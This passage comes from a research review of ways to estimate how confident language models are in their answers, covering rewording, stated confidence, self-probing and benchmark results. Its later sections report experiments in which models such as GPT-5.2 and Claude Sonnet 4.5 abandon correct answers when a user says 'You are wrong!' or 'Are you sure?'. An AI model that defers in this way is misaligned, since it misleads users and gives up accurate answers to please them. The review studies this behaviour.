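But the comparison does not separate the effect of the altered prompts from the effect of training. Pedapati and colleagues did not train the same regression on plain repeats alone, which would be a natural control. With 250 marked answers, the GPT-4 advantage disappears on two of the four question sets. On GPT-4, the best untrained score on all four sets was the average confidence stated in five answers, which beat all six measures of how much the answers vary. A fair test of prompt changes would therefore have to include this average in the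 regression as well.

The grading may also favor the method, as in the study by Xiao and colleagues, because the researchers used overlap in wording both to grade answers and to measure agreement.

### Which rewording mattered where

The regression weights give some idea of which changes are useful. On TriviaQA and CoQA, agreement between plain repeats had the largest weight for all four models. On SQuAD, agreement after moving sentences around had the largest weight for all four. On Natural Questions, agreement after translation into French and back had the largest weight for three of the four.

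The SQuAD result makes sense because, when the answer is in the passage, the model is more likely to err by picking out the wrong fact than by not knowing the right one. In the researchers' example, a passage about the Normans mentions France, Denmark, Iceland and Norway, and the question is which country Normandy is in. Reordering the sentences should not change the answer if the model has understood the passage, but it may if the model is relying on which country comes first or last.

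But CoQA also has passages, and plain repeats mattered most there. The weights are only a rough guide, because if two types of change produce similar scores, the regression can give most of the weight to one even though the other would have worked almost as well.

Rewording has to preserve the meaning, which is hard to guarantee. Pedapati and colleagues chose machine translation because a language model asked to paraphrase a long passage left parts of it out. They then checked whether the original text entailed each new version, and on SQuAD it did more than 99% of the time. This check can detect added claims but not missing ones, because the original still entails a passage that has lost the sentence the model needs to answer the question.

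The weights carry over between models. Pedapati and colleagues set them using answers from Mistral 7B, a small model, and applied them to GPT-4's answers on TriviaQA. The AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for weights set on GPT-4 itself. A user could therefore save money by using a cheaper model to collect the many answers to questions with known solutions that setting the weights requires. Those questions would still need to be similar to the ones the user cares about, because the most useful changes differed between question sets.

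The method did much worse on summaries, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.77 on two older models built for summarizing news articles. Two good summaries of the same article may share few words.

### Starting the answer with a phrase

All these methods need several extra answers. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* tests whether one extra answer can be enough. The researchers started GPT-3's second answer with a set phrase, as described earlier, and used about 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, which requires connecting several facts, and Natural Questions. People checked whether the answers were right and whether they agreed with each other.

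| Opening phrase | Question set | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It must be" | HotpotQA | 83% | 33% |
| "I am not sure but it could be" | HotpotQA | 88% | 45% |
| "It must be" | Natural Questions | 89% | 41% |
| "I am not sure but it could be" | Natural Questions | 90% | 43% |

GPT-3 answered about 35% of HotpotQA questions correctly. By Bayes' rule, an answer that stayed the same after "It must be" had a 57% chance of being right, while one that changed had only a 12% chance. This is a large difference for one extra call to the model. For a model this weak, the test was more useful for rejecting answers than for confirming them.

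The researchers then automated the comparison and ran it on several thousand questions from each set. The AUROC for "It must be" was 0.75 on HotpotQA and 0.72 on Natural Questions. For "I am not sure but it could be", it was 0.73 and 0.74. SelfCheckGPT, a method that checks whether an answer contradicts other sampled answers, scored 0.73 and 0.68 with eight samples. The single extra call therefore did about as well as eight plain samples, or better.

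The confident and doubtful phrases had almost the same average AUROC, so the title's emphasis on uncertainty is a little misleading. Expressing doubt did not make GPT-3 act doubtful. Changing the text just before the answer was enough to change many wrong answers, whatever the new text said. This agrees with the small effect of hint strength on StrategyQA, and with the finding that random web text worked almost as well as a carefully written sentence.

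The method may not transfer well to current chat models. GPT-3 continued the text it was given, so the researchers could write the start of its answer. A user of a chat service usually has to ask the model to begin with the phrase, and the model can reason before it does so. It may therefore have already chosen an answer by the time it writes "It must be".

### Which changes are worth the extra calls

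For arithmetic and other questions with many possible answers, repeating the same prompt is the sensible choice. It had the best AUROC on GSM8K, requires no hints, and avoids the risk of accidentally changing the problem. Paraphrasing was the worst of the three sampling methods on GSM8K. The practical value on school math is now small because current models rarely get such problems wrong, but the same reasoning should apply to harder calculations.

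In the one head-to-head test, misleading hints were slightly worse than plain repeats at ranking GPT-3.5's answers. They require just as many answers from the model, plus a supply of plausible wrong answers. They could still be useful where a provider's settings make a model return nearly the same answer every time, because plain repeats would then show little variation. None of these four studies tested misleading hints on a model newer than GPT-3.5, so it is unclear how well they work on current models.

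A neutral sentence is probably a better choice for someone who already plans to repeat the question. Putting a different sentence before each repeat requires no extra answers, and even random text seems to do no harm on average. This would likely raise AUROC by a few hundredths, with the best evidence coming from commonsense questions. For questions about a supplied passage, shuffling the passage's sentences is worth trying first, unless their order carries meaning, as in a story or a set of instructions.

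None of the changes helped much on professional law and high-school statistics. With an AUROC of 0.60, a wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than a right one 40% of the time. For questions like these, the money for thirty more answers is better spent on looking up the rule or checking the calculation.

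## Benchmarks of models judging their own answers in words

A model can state its confidence in the same reply as its answer, or it can judge the answer afterwards in a separate session, which is called self-probing. Most benchmarks measure confidence stated with the answer, because that takes only an extra line in the prompt. Far fewer measure self-probing directly, and some of the best evidence about it comes from closely related methods.

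### Numbers between 80 and 100

In their 2023 tests, Xiong and colleagues first asked each model for an answer and a confidence percentage in one reply, with no reasoning. The models mostly wrote numbers from 80% to 100%, usually multiples of five. The table gives averages over eight question sets.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.44 | 0.56 |
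| GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best of the five models, but when a wrong answer was compared with a right one, it still gave the wrong answer a higher confidence score more than a third of the time, counting each tie as half.

Xiong and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating people, who also talk about confidence in round numbers and often exaggerate it. Telling ChatGPT that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" didn't help. The ECE was 0.27 and the AUROC was 0.57 with the first prompt, and they were 0.28 and 0.59 with the second.

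### What self-probing added

Xiong and colleagues then compared five prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using five question sets. The prompts were a plain prompt, self-probing, step-by-step reasoning, a prompt asking for a separate confidence for each step, and the Top-K prompt, which asks for several guesses.

Self-probing had the most consistent advantage over the plain prompt on GPT-4, while Top-K did best on GPT-3.5. No prompt was best on every question set. The gains were mostly in ECE, and the average AUROC across prompts stayed close to chance. Xiong and colleagues considered Top-K about as good as self-probing on GPT-4, so self-probing's extra session added little even on that model.

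It makes sense that self-probing suits the stronger model, because finding a fault in an answer takes some ability. Kadavath and colleagues, who read P(True) from token probabilities, also found that larger models were better judges. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now old.

With the prompt that asked for a confidence at each step, the final confidence was the product of the step confidences, so five steps at 95% each gave 77%. Compared with reasoning followed by a single number, this raised GPT-3.5's average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.60, with most of the gain on date questions. But calibration worsened on the GSM8K math problems, where ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.22. Multiplying lowers the confidence in long solutions even when every step is right.

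### How a constant score gets a low ECE

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and gave 100% confidence to every answer. Its ECE was therefore 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, which looks excellent, but its AUROC was 0.5 because every answer had the same confidence.

Without reasoning, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 on these problems but an AUROC of 0.81. Reasoning improved its accuracy and ECE, but users could no longer pick out the remaining errors from its stated confidence.

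The same thing happened less dramatically with GPT-3.5. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, followed by the result with it:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28% → 80% | 0.66 → 0.10 |
| Date Understanding | 47% → 73% | 0.48 → 0.23 |
| StrategyQA | 66% → 68% | 0.26 → 0.22 |
| Professional law | 46% → 52% | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Business ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.23 → 0.30 |

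In every row, ECE changed by about as much as accuracy, in the opposite direction. On business ethics, for example, reasoning lowered accuracy and raised ECE. A model that wrote about 90% for every question would produce the same pattern. A prompt that lowers ECE may therefore not have improved the model's judgment of its answers.

### Written numbers against token probabilities

Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with scores computed from token probabilities. They summarized the difference as an AUROC of 0.522 for stated confidence and 0.605 for token probabilities, and called the gap narrow. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the gap was narrow because neither score worked well.

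This comparison used GPT-3, the oldest model in the study, and confidence stated with the answer. It says nothing direct about self-probing.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They had nine models answer factual questions, then used a second prompt to ask for the probability that "your answer" was correct. This is close to self-probing, except that the prompt identifies the answer as the model's own. The written score had an average AUROC of 0.63, against 0.77 for P(True).

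The gap varied a lot between models. It was 0.73 against 0.74 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.60 against 0.75 on Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model. On OLMo-32B, the written score was no better than guessing.

The written scores also had an average Brier score of 0.38, worse than the 0.34 that Xia and colleagues got from random numbers, because they were so overconfident. Their AUROC was above 0.5, so they did contain some information about which answers were correct. Recalibrating them on answers marked right or wrong could correct much of the overconfidence.

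### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested confidence stated with the answer on 15 more recent models. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have trained on them. There are 50 of each type:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
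- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
- unknowable facts, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Each model answered every question three times, giving a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence can expect a score of 0.1875. The score depends partly on accuracy, so for comparison the last column below gives the Brier score each participant would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

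| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
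| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score, but Opus 4.6 gained about twice as much from varying its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched its score largely by being right more often. The volunteer gained the most from varying confidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 gained nothing. Flash-Lite would have scored far better if it had stated 55% confidence every time.

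ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five models scored worse than the guesser's 0.1875. That is a harsh standard for Opus 4.1, which beat its own constant score. The guesser gets a respectable Brier score by being reliably ignorant.

The best models gave lower confidence scores as well as high ones. Opus 4.6 used the full range, and its answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. Flash-Lite mostly gave scores of either about 25% or 80% to 100%. It was one of the newest models tested, so newer models don't necessarily estimate their confidence well. Larger models within a family generally did better.

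The mix of questions makes the task easier, because a model can improve its Brier score a lot just by recognizing that nobody could know the color of the kiosk, even if it can't tell its right calculations from its wrong ones. Even on questions like this one, the stronger models were underconfident. They gave 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, perhaps because some colors are more likely for a kiosk.

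Small differences in the ranking mean little with only 200 questions and one volunteer. The volunteer's accuracies on the four types average 66%, not the reported 70.5%, so the human comparison is approximate.

### Favorite numbers and different scales

Confidence scores still cluster in models from 2025 and 2026. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six of these models to answer questions on general knowledge, school math and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100.

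| Model | Most common number | Share of replies | Share of the top three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 available confidence scores. When GPT-5.2 gave a score of 95, it was right 85% of the time, and when Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

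Dai and Wang report AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88, far above the 2023 results, but Gemini's figure of 0.79 is hard to accept. The answers it rated 100 were right about as often as its answers overall (78%). If all the answers were pooled, so many ties at 100 would limit the AUROC to about 0.57. Dai and Wang averaged over three question sets, which could explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the clustering figures.

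They then varied the confidence scale. To compare scales, they took the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers with confidence above a cutoff, converted both to z-scores (distances from the middle of a normal curve), and subtracted the second from the first. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones pass the cutoff, the result is 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.36. Dividing this by a similar separation at the model's own cutoff gives an efficiency ratio, where 1 means no loss.

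A scale from 0 to 20 gave a higher ratio than one from 0 to 100 for every model. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worst.

Part of this gain may come from the cutoffs, which were 0.9 and 0.95 on every scale after conversion. A score above 0.95 means at least 96 on the long scale, so the score GPT-5.2 gives most often falls just short. On the short scale, only 20 passes. Moving a model's most common score across a cutoff can change the ratio even if the model judges its answers no better. A shorter scale is still easy to try, provided the user sets new cutoffs for it.

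Raising the bottom of the 0 to 100 scale to 60 was a bad idea because the models still answered near the top instead of spreading out. On the new scale, 95 converts to (95 − 60)/40, or 87.5%, so a model that writes its usual 95 is recorded as less confident only because of the conversion. The models also still preferred round numbers on ranges such as 0 to 73.

### Hedging in words but not in numbers

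A model may give a high confidence score even when it would hedge in a sentence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 450 short puzzles with its reasoning mode turned off. In a typical puzzle, the model is told that a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and must say whether it is in the blue box. The correct answer is some form of "maybe".

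The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the undecidable puzzles when it completed a sentence about the pencil, and in 27% when it could answer "I don't know". When it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of these puzzles.

Some of those fives may be defensible. The prompt asked how confident the model was "about the answer", and a model could be completely sure that the clues don't settle the question. The model did not have to write an answer before the number, so nobody can tell what the five referred to.

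The researchers also examined the model's internals with transcoders, which break a layer's computation into many separate features. Certainty seemed to be the default, produced by a broad set of features that were active in both kinds of puzzle. Uncertainty depended on a small dedicated set. Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features reduced correct hedging from 99% to zero, whereas suppressing the top 20 certainty features changed nothing.

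Strengthening the uncertainty features to 2.5 times their normal activity turned 32 of 34 overconfident sentences into hedged ones. At three times, 30 of 82 answers in which the model had wrongly committed became "I don't know". But only one of 241 ratings dropped below 5, because the model already gave the token "5" a probability of about 95%.

These results come from one small model without reasoning, so the percentages won't carry over to a leading commercial model. They do suggest an easy precaution, reading the sentence as well as the number. If a self-probing reply describes the answer as one that "might" be right and then gives 95, the word may be the better guide.

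### Whether the score survives rewording

Xia and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked the model for its confidence in seven ways. They changed the scale, swapped "probability" for "certainty" or "confidence", and let the model choose from 13 phrases between "Almost No Chance" and "Almost Certain". The score had an average standard deviation of about 0.10 across the seven prompts. The standard deviation was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for OLMo-7B, the smallest model. GPT-4o's confidence in one answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

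They conclude that written confidence is more sensitive to the prompt than the other scores they tested, including P(True). But they tested written confidence by rewording the request for the confidence number, and P(True) by rewording the earlier request for the answer. When they reworded only the request for the answer, written confidence varied by 0.03, compared with 0.06 for P(True). Written confidence is therefore sensitive mainly to the wording of the confidence question, which a user can keep fixed.

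A second test is more worrying for self-probing. A useful score should change when the answer changes, so Xia and colleagues measured how much further apart the scores were for different answers than for equivalent ones. The difference averaged 0.23 for P(True) but only 0.07 for written confidence, which is less than the 0.09 for random numbers. Asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, the Mistral model gave 0.85 or 0.95 to every answer it had produced, including drama, rock and reggae. Such scores can't be used to choose between answers, though they may show that a question is easy.

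### Confidence after long reasoning

In 2023, reasoning removed all the variation from GPT-4's confidence on GSM8K. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found nearly the opposite with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. They controlled how long the model reasoned before stating its answer and confidence. If it stopped too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

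The AUROC over 270 questions rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

The table compares this with semantic entropy, the spread in meaning among ten short answers. Together, the ten answers use about as many tokens as one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning.

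| Method | Facts: accuracy | Facts: AUROC | Math: accuracy | Math: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten short answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

The factual questions are the strongest evidence, because the model got much better at recognizing when it had failed even though its accuracy hardly changed. Semantic entropy still ranked answers better for about the same number of tokens, though the answers it ranked on math were much worse.

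The prompt may explain the contrast with GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues asked for a step-by-step solution, whereas Podolak and Verma told the model to keep reassessing its confidence and to consider what it might be missing, so it reasoned partly about its own uncertainty. ConfidenceBench gives a little independent support. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard and 0.121 with high, while its accuracy stayed within two points.

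Podolak and Verma then tested whether DeepSeek's stated confidence added any information to its reasoning. They gave the reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers DeepSeek had considered and predicted which one it would choose. They used the spread of this prediction as a confidence score. With the longest reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence.

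They take this as evidence that the model has no hidden sense of confidence to report and can only summarize the alternatives it has written out, but the data don't establish that much. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on individual answers. GPT-4o-mini may also have known some of the answers. And because the model was prompted to reflect on its confidence, its reasoning contained remarks such as "My confidence is high", which a reader could use directly to estimate confidence.

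If the original reasoning is available, a cheap second model can read it and produce a confidence score about as good as the answering model's own. Self-probing doesn't give the judge that reasoning, so the judge needs enough space to work through the question again. The original self-probing prompt asks for concise reasoning, and allowing longer reasoning is probably worth testing, especially on factual questions.

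### Testing the alternatives as well

If a model gives 95% to drama, rock and reggae alike, a user can discover this by probing all three. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* turns this check into a score. The model judges its answer and several alternatives in separate calls, and the method divides the answer's confidence by the total:

C = f(a) / max(1, f(a) + Σ wᵢ f(dᵢ)),

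where f(a) is the confidence in the answer, f(dᵢ) is the confidence in alternative i, and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1. An NLI model sets the weights. An alternative counts for less if it repeats another one or doesn't contradict the answer.

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 1858 as the launch year of the *Great Eastern*, 60% to 1857 and 30% to 1859. Only one year can be right, but the confidences add up to 170%, so the score for 1858 falls to 0.8/1.7 ≈ 0.47. If the other years had got 10% and 5%, the total would be below 100% and the score would stay at 0.80.

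The model has to rate each candidate in a separate call. If it rates them all in one reply, as with Top-K, it can make the numbers add up to 100%, which hides the problem.

The method assumes that a model with little information about a subject accepts almost any suggested answer, and inflates its confidence in all the candidates by about the same factor. A test with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions gave this some support, since the total confidence across candidates was higher on average when the model's answer was wrong.

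The full method, DINCO, averages this score with self-consistency. Using token probabilities on Qwen3-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.88 on trivia, compared with 0.82 for P(True) alone and 0.79 for self-consistency. Self-consistency still scored lower than DINCO when raised to 100 samples.

A text-only user gets much less. Here are the results on SimpleQA, with ECE followed by AUROC:

| Score | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
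|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.34 / 0.63 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Self-consistency | 0.22 / 0.75 | 0.17 / 0.75 |
| Divided self-check, text only | 0.21 / 0.61 | 0.21 / 0.60 |
| DINCO, text only | 0.16 / 0.61 | 0.08 / 0.70 |
| DINCO with token probabilities | 0.09 / 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.76 |

Text-only DINCO had a better ECE than self-consistency on both models but a worse AUROC. Recalibration can fix ECE but not AUROC, so self-consistency is the better choice here for a user who has some answers already marked right or wrong. The confidence numbers that the models write seem to be the weak part of text-only DINCO, because the same method ranked answers well when it used token probabilities.

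### Making the model reconsider each option

Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, had models check their own judgments within a single reply. Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B rated conversations on ordered scales. For each possible rating, the model gave an initial opinion, looked for mistakes in it, gave a final opinion, and wrote a probability. The rating with the highest probability became the answer.

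The second step adjusts the confidence for distance, on the principle that doubt between 4 and 5 matters less than doubt between 4 and 1. If E is the chosen rating and Cᵢ is the probability written for rating i,

C = Σ Cᵢ / (1 + |i − E|) ÷ Σ Cᵢ.

If the model gives 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.2 each to 3 and 5, the result is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. This exceeds the 0.6 the model gave its choice because the formula also partly counts the probability on nearby ratings. A model that spreads its probability evenly over five ratings and picks the middle one gets 0.53, although it has only a 20% chance of being exactly right.

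On 314 customer conversations, the results were mixed:

| Method | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for each rating | 0.138 | 0.169 | 0.591 |
| With reflection | 0.256 | 0.301 | 0.697 |
| With reflection and distance | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.740 |
| Reflection with one stated confidence | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.687 |

Reflection improved the ranking but made the confidence scores much less accurate, and the distance formula mostly corrected this. The simpler prompt in the last row had the best Brier score and ECE. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute its low ECE partly to the data, in which some ratings were much more common than others. Their full method did best overall on a public set of rated conversations. It suits ordered answers such as ratings and severity levels, but the distance formula makes no sense for answers without an order, such as names.

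### Combining self-checks with agreement

Self-checks and repeated answers can miss different errors, which is the case for using both. BSDetector, a method by Chen and Mueller (2024) in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*, takes a weighted average:

C = βO + (1 − β)S.

O measures how well several new answers agree with the original. For S, the model is asked whether the proposed answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain. These replies score 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively, and S is the average score over more than one such question. The method needs no token probabilities. In tests on GPT-3 and ChatGPT, it identified wrong answers better than the alternatives tested.

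With β = 0.7, an agreement score of 0.80 and a self-check score of 0.85 give a combined confidence of 0.56 + 0.255 ≈ 0.82. If the model always repeats a false answer and then scores it 0.90 in the self-check, the combined confidence is 0.97.

DINCO has the same form, with β = 0.5. In its text-only results on GPT-4.1, giving a poor self-check equal weight with agreement lowered the AUROC to 0.61, from 0.75 for agreement alone. It is safer to use the self-check only to break ties. Five repeats give agreement scores 0.2 apart, so if β is above 5/6, the self-check cannot move an answer above one with more matches. It can still separate the many answers that match on all five repeats, which agreement alone scores equally.

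Xiong and colleagues tried another combination, Pair-Rank, which ignores the written percentages and uses only the order of the guesses. The model produces several Top-K lists. The method then looks for probabilities under which answer u comes before answer v with probability

P(u) / (P(u) + P(v)).

If 1858 comes before 1857 in four lists out of five, and there are no other candidates, the best fit is 80% for 1858 and 20% for 1857. The fit uses only the order of the answers, so a model's habit of writing 95% doesn't affect it as long as the order stays the same.

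With GPT-4 and five lists per question, Pair-Rank's ECE averaged 0.069 across six question sets, compared with 0.120 for plain agreement. The 0.028 that Xiong and colleagues highlight is for one set, on sports. They report an average of 0.148 for Avg-Conf, which weights each answer by its stated confidence, but the six results in that row average 0.115.

Pair-Rank is a reasonable choice for someone who needs usable probabilities and has no marked answers for recalibration. For deciding which answers to check first, it was hardly better than plain agreement, which counts matching answers. The average AUROC was 0.68 for Pair-Rank and 0.67 for plain agreement.

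## Experiments on why models keep, change or endorse an answer

Induced consistency treats a changed answer as a sign of doubt, and self-probing treats a high rating as a sign of knowledge. But a model may change its answer because the user seems to want a different one or to know better, which researchers call deference or sycophancy. It may also rate an answer highly just because the answer is its own. Benchmarks compare scores with correctness, which can't separate these causes. Experiments can separate them by keeping the question and the answer the same and changing one other thing, such as the wording of a challenge or whether the model sees its earlier answer.

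### Asking "Are you sure?"

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answer classification questions, such as whether an argument was logically valid. A simulated user then challenged each answer in the same conversation, without suggesting another. They ran this "FlipFlop experiment" 67,640 times. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

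Doubt explains part of this, because all ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, while GPT-3.5 changed 80% and 55%.

These rates show roughly how well a single challenge ranks a model's answers. If an answer scores 1 when the model keeps it and 0 when the model changes it,

AUROC = 0.5 + (w − r)/2,

where w is the share of wrong answers that changed and r is the share of right answers that changed. This gives 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.62 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 gave up right answers five times as often, yet the challenge ranked its answers about equally well. The ranking was worst for PaLM 2, which hardly ever changed an answer (0.51), and Llama 2 13B, which changed most of them (0.52).

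The wording of the challenge had a large effect:

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21% | 31% | 0.55 |
| "Are you sure?" | 25% | 36% | 0.56 |
| The user claims a Ph.D. in linguistics and disagrees | 44% | 58% | 0.57 |
| The user's teacher said the answer is wrong | 52% | 64% | 0.56 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54% | 69% | 0.57 |

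Adding "I don't think so" more than doubled the share of right answers that the models gave up. The phrase contains no information about the question, so most of that increase must be deference. The increase didn't hurt the ranking, because the models gave up more of their wrong answers too.

These rates don't apply directly to induced consistency, because here the model could see its first answer and had to find a replacement itself.

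Laban and colleagues also tried to reduce this deference through training. They gave Mistral 7B artificial conversations in which it had to change its answer half the time and confirm it the other half. The best version reduced the accuracy loss from 9.5 points to 3.8, but the loss was still 13 points on the hardest tasks and challenges. Training on a single task increased the loss. They point out that a model trained never to change its answer would have no loss. Such a model would also give every answer a perfect induced consistency score, so a smaller accuracy loss doesn't necessarily mean a better confidence score.

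### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, ran a similar test on newer models. Their Certainty Robustness Benchmark has 200 math and reasoning questions. After each answer, they sent "Are you sure?" in one copy of the conversation and "You are wrong!" in another.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": lost / corrected | "You are wrong!": lost / corrected |
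|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its right answers after "You are wrong!" but only 7% after "Are you sure?". GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, giving up 23% after "You are wrong!" and 54% after "Are you sure?". Both challenges followed the same first answers, so the models' doubt about those answers can't explain the difference. GPT-5.2's pattern is odd, since a flat contradiction should be harder to resist than a question. Replies are scored only as right or wrong, so one that withdrew an answer without offering another would presumably count as a lost answer. This may account for some of the 72 lost answers.

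The table doesn't show how well the challenges separated right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers didn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. When GPT-5.2 was asked "Are you sure?", the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.27, if the model kept every wrong answer it didn't correct, to 0.73, if it changed them all to other wrong answers. Gemini's was at least 0.61.

Two of the benchmark's summary numbers are less useful than these counts. The robustness score gives one point for losing a right answer and one for correcting a wrong answer, so it is just the average of the accuracy before and after the challenge. The calibration score adds the model's stated confidence when it is right and subtracts it when it is wrong. Gemini got the highest total, 13,795, which Saadat and Nemzer read as a sign of good calibration, but a model that gave the same answers and stated 100% confidence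 every time would have scored 13,800.

### Does low confidence predict giving way?

If a changed answer shows doubt, answers that start with low confidence should change first. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested this in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* with six models and yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. Each model received up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, they asked the original question again and read the answer from the probability of the first token. They ignored what the model wrote back to the persuader, because a model can reject an argument in words and still change its answer.

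In one version of the experiment, the model also rated its confidence from 0 to 5. Its confidence stayed high for answers it kept through every message, while for answers it changed, confidence started lower and fell from message to message until the model switched. This supports reading a changed answer as a sign of doubt, at least within a conversation. But the differences were small, and answers that later changed still had an average starting confidence of 4.2.

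The models' robustness differed far more than their confidence would suggest. On a measure where 100% means that no right answer became wrong, GPT-4o-mini averaged 72% over the three subjects and Llama 3.2 3B averaged 3.5%. Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen 2.5 scored 49% with 7 billion parameters and 33% with 72 billion.

Asking the model to state its confidence lowered average robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, by 19 points on average for GPT-4o-mini, but raised it by 36 points for Mistral 7B on general facts. Avg-Conf, which weights each hinted answer by its stated confidence, requires this request every time. The request may change how many answers the model keeps despite the hints, so a user can't assume that the plain and weighted scores measure the same behavior.

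Huang and colleagues instructed models to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments" and tested them on questions where they had previously yielded to persuasion. The instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness from 60% to 95%, but Qwen 2.5 7B's only from 39% to 42%. This measure counts only correct answers that became wrong. If the instruction makes a model equally resistant to changing its wrong answers, it won't improve the ranking of answers by confidence.

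### How deference distorts induced consistency

Scores from two models can be impossible to compare, because deference lowers the scores of right answers and stubbornness raises the scores of wrong ones. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and challenged one model with the other's answer, in the form "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." GPT-4.1 adopted the suggestion for 10% of its right answers and 33% of its wrong ones. Llama 4 Scout adopted it for 84% of its right answers and almost 100% of its wrong ones. GPT-4.1 was thus about four times as likely to keep a wrong answer as Llama 4 Scout was to keep a right one.

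Within one model, the damage depends on whether the deference is equal across questions. Suppose that an answer would survive a share s of the hints if only the model's doubt mattered, but that the model also defers to a random share d of all hints, whatever the question. The expected score is then

C = (1 − d)s.

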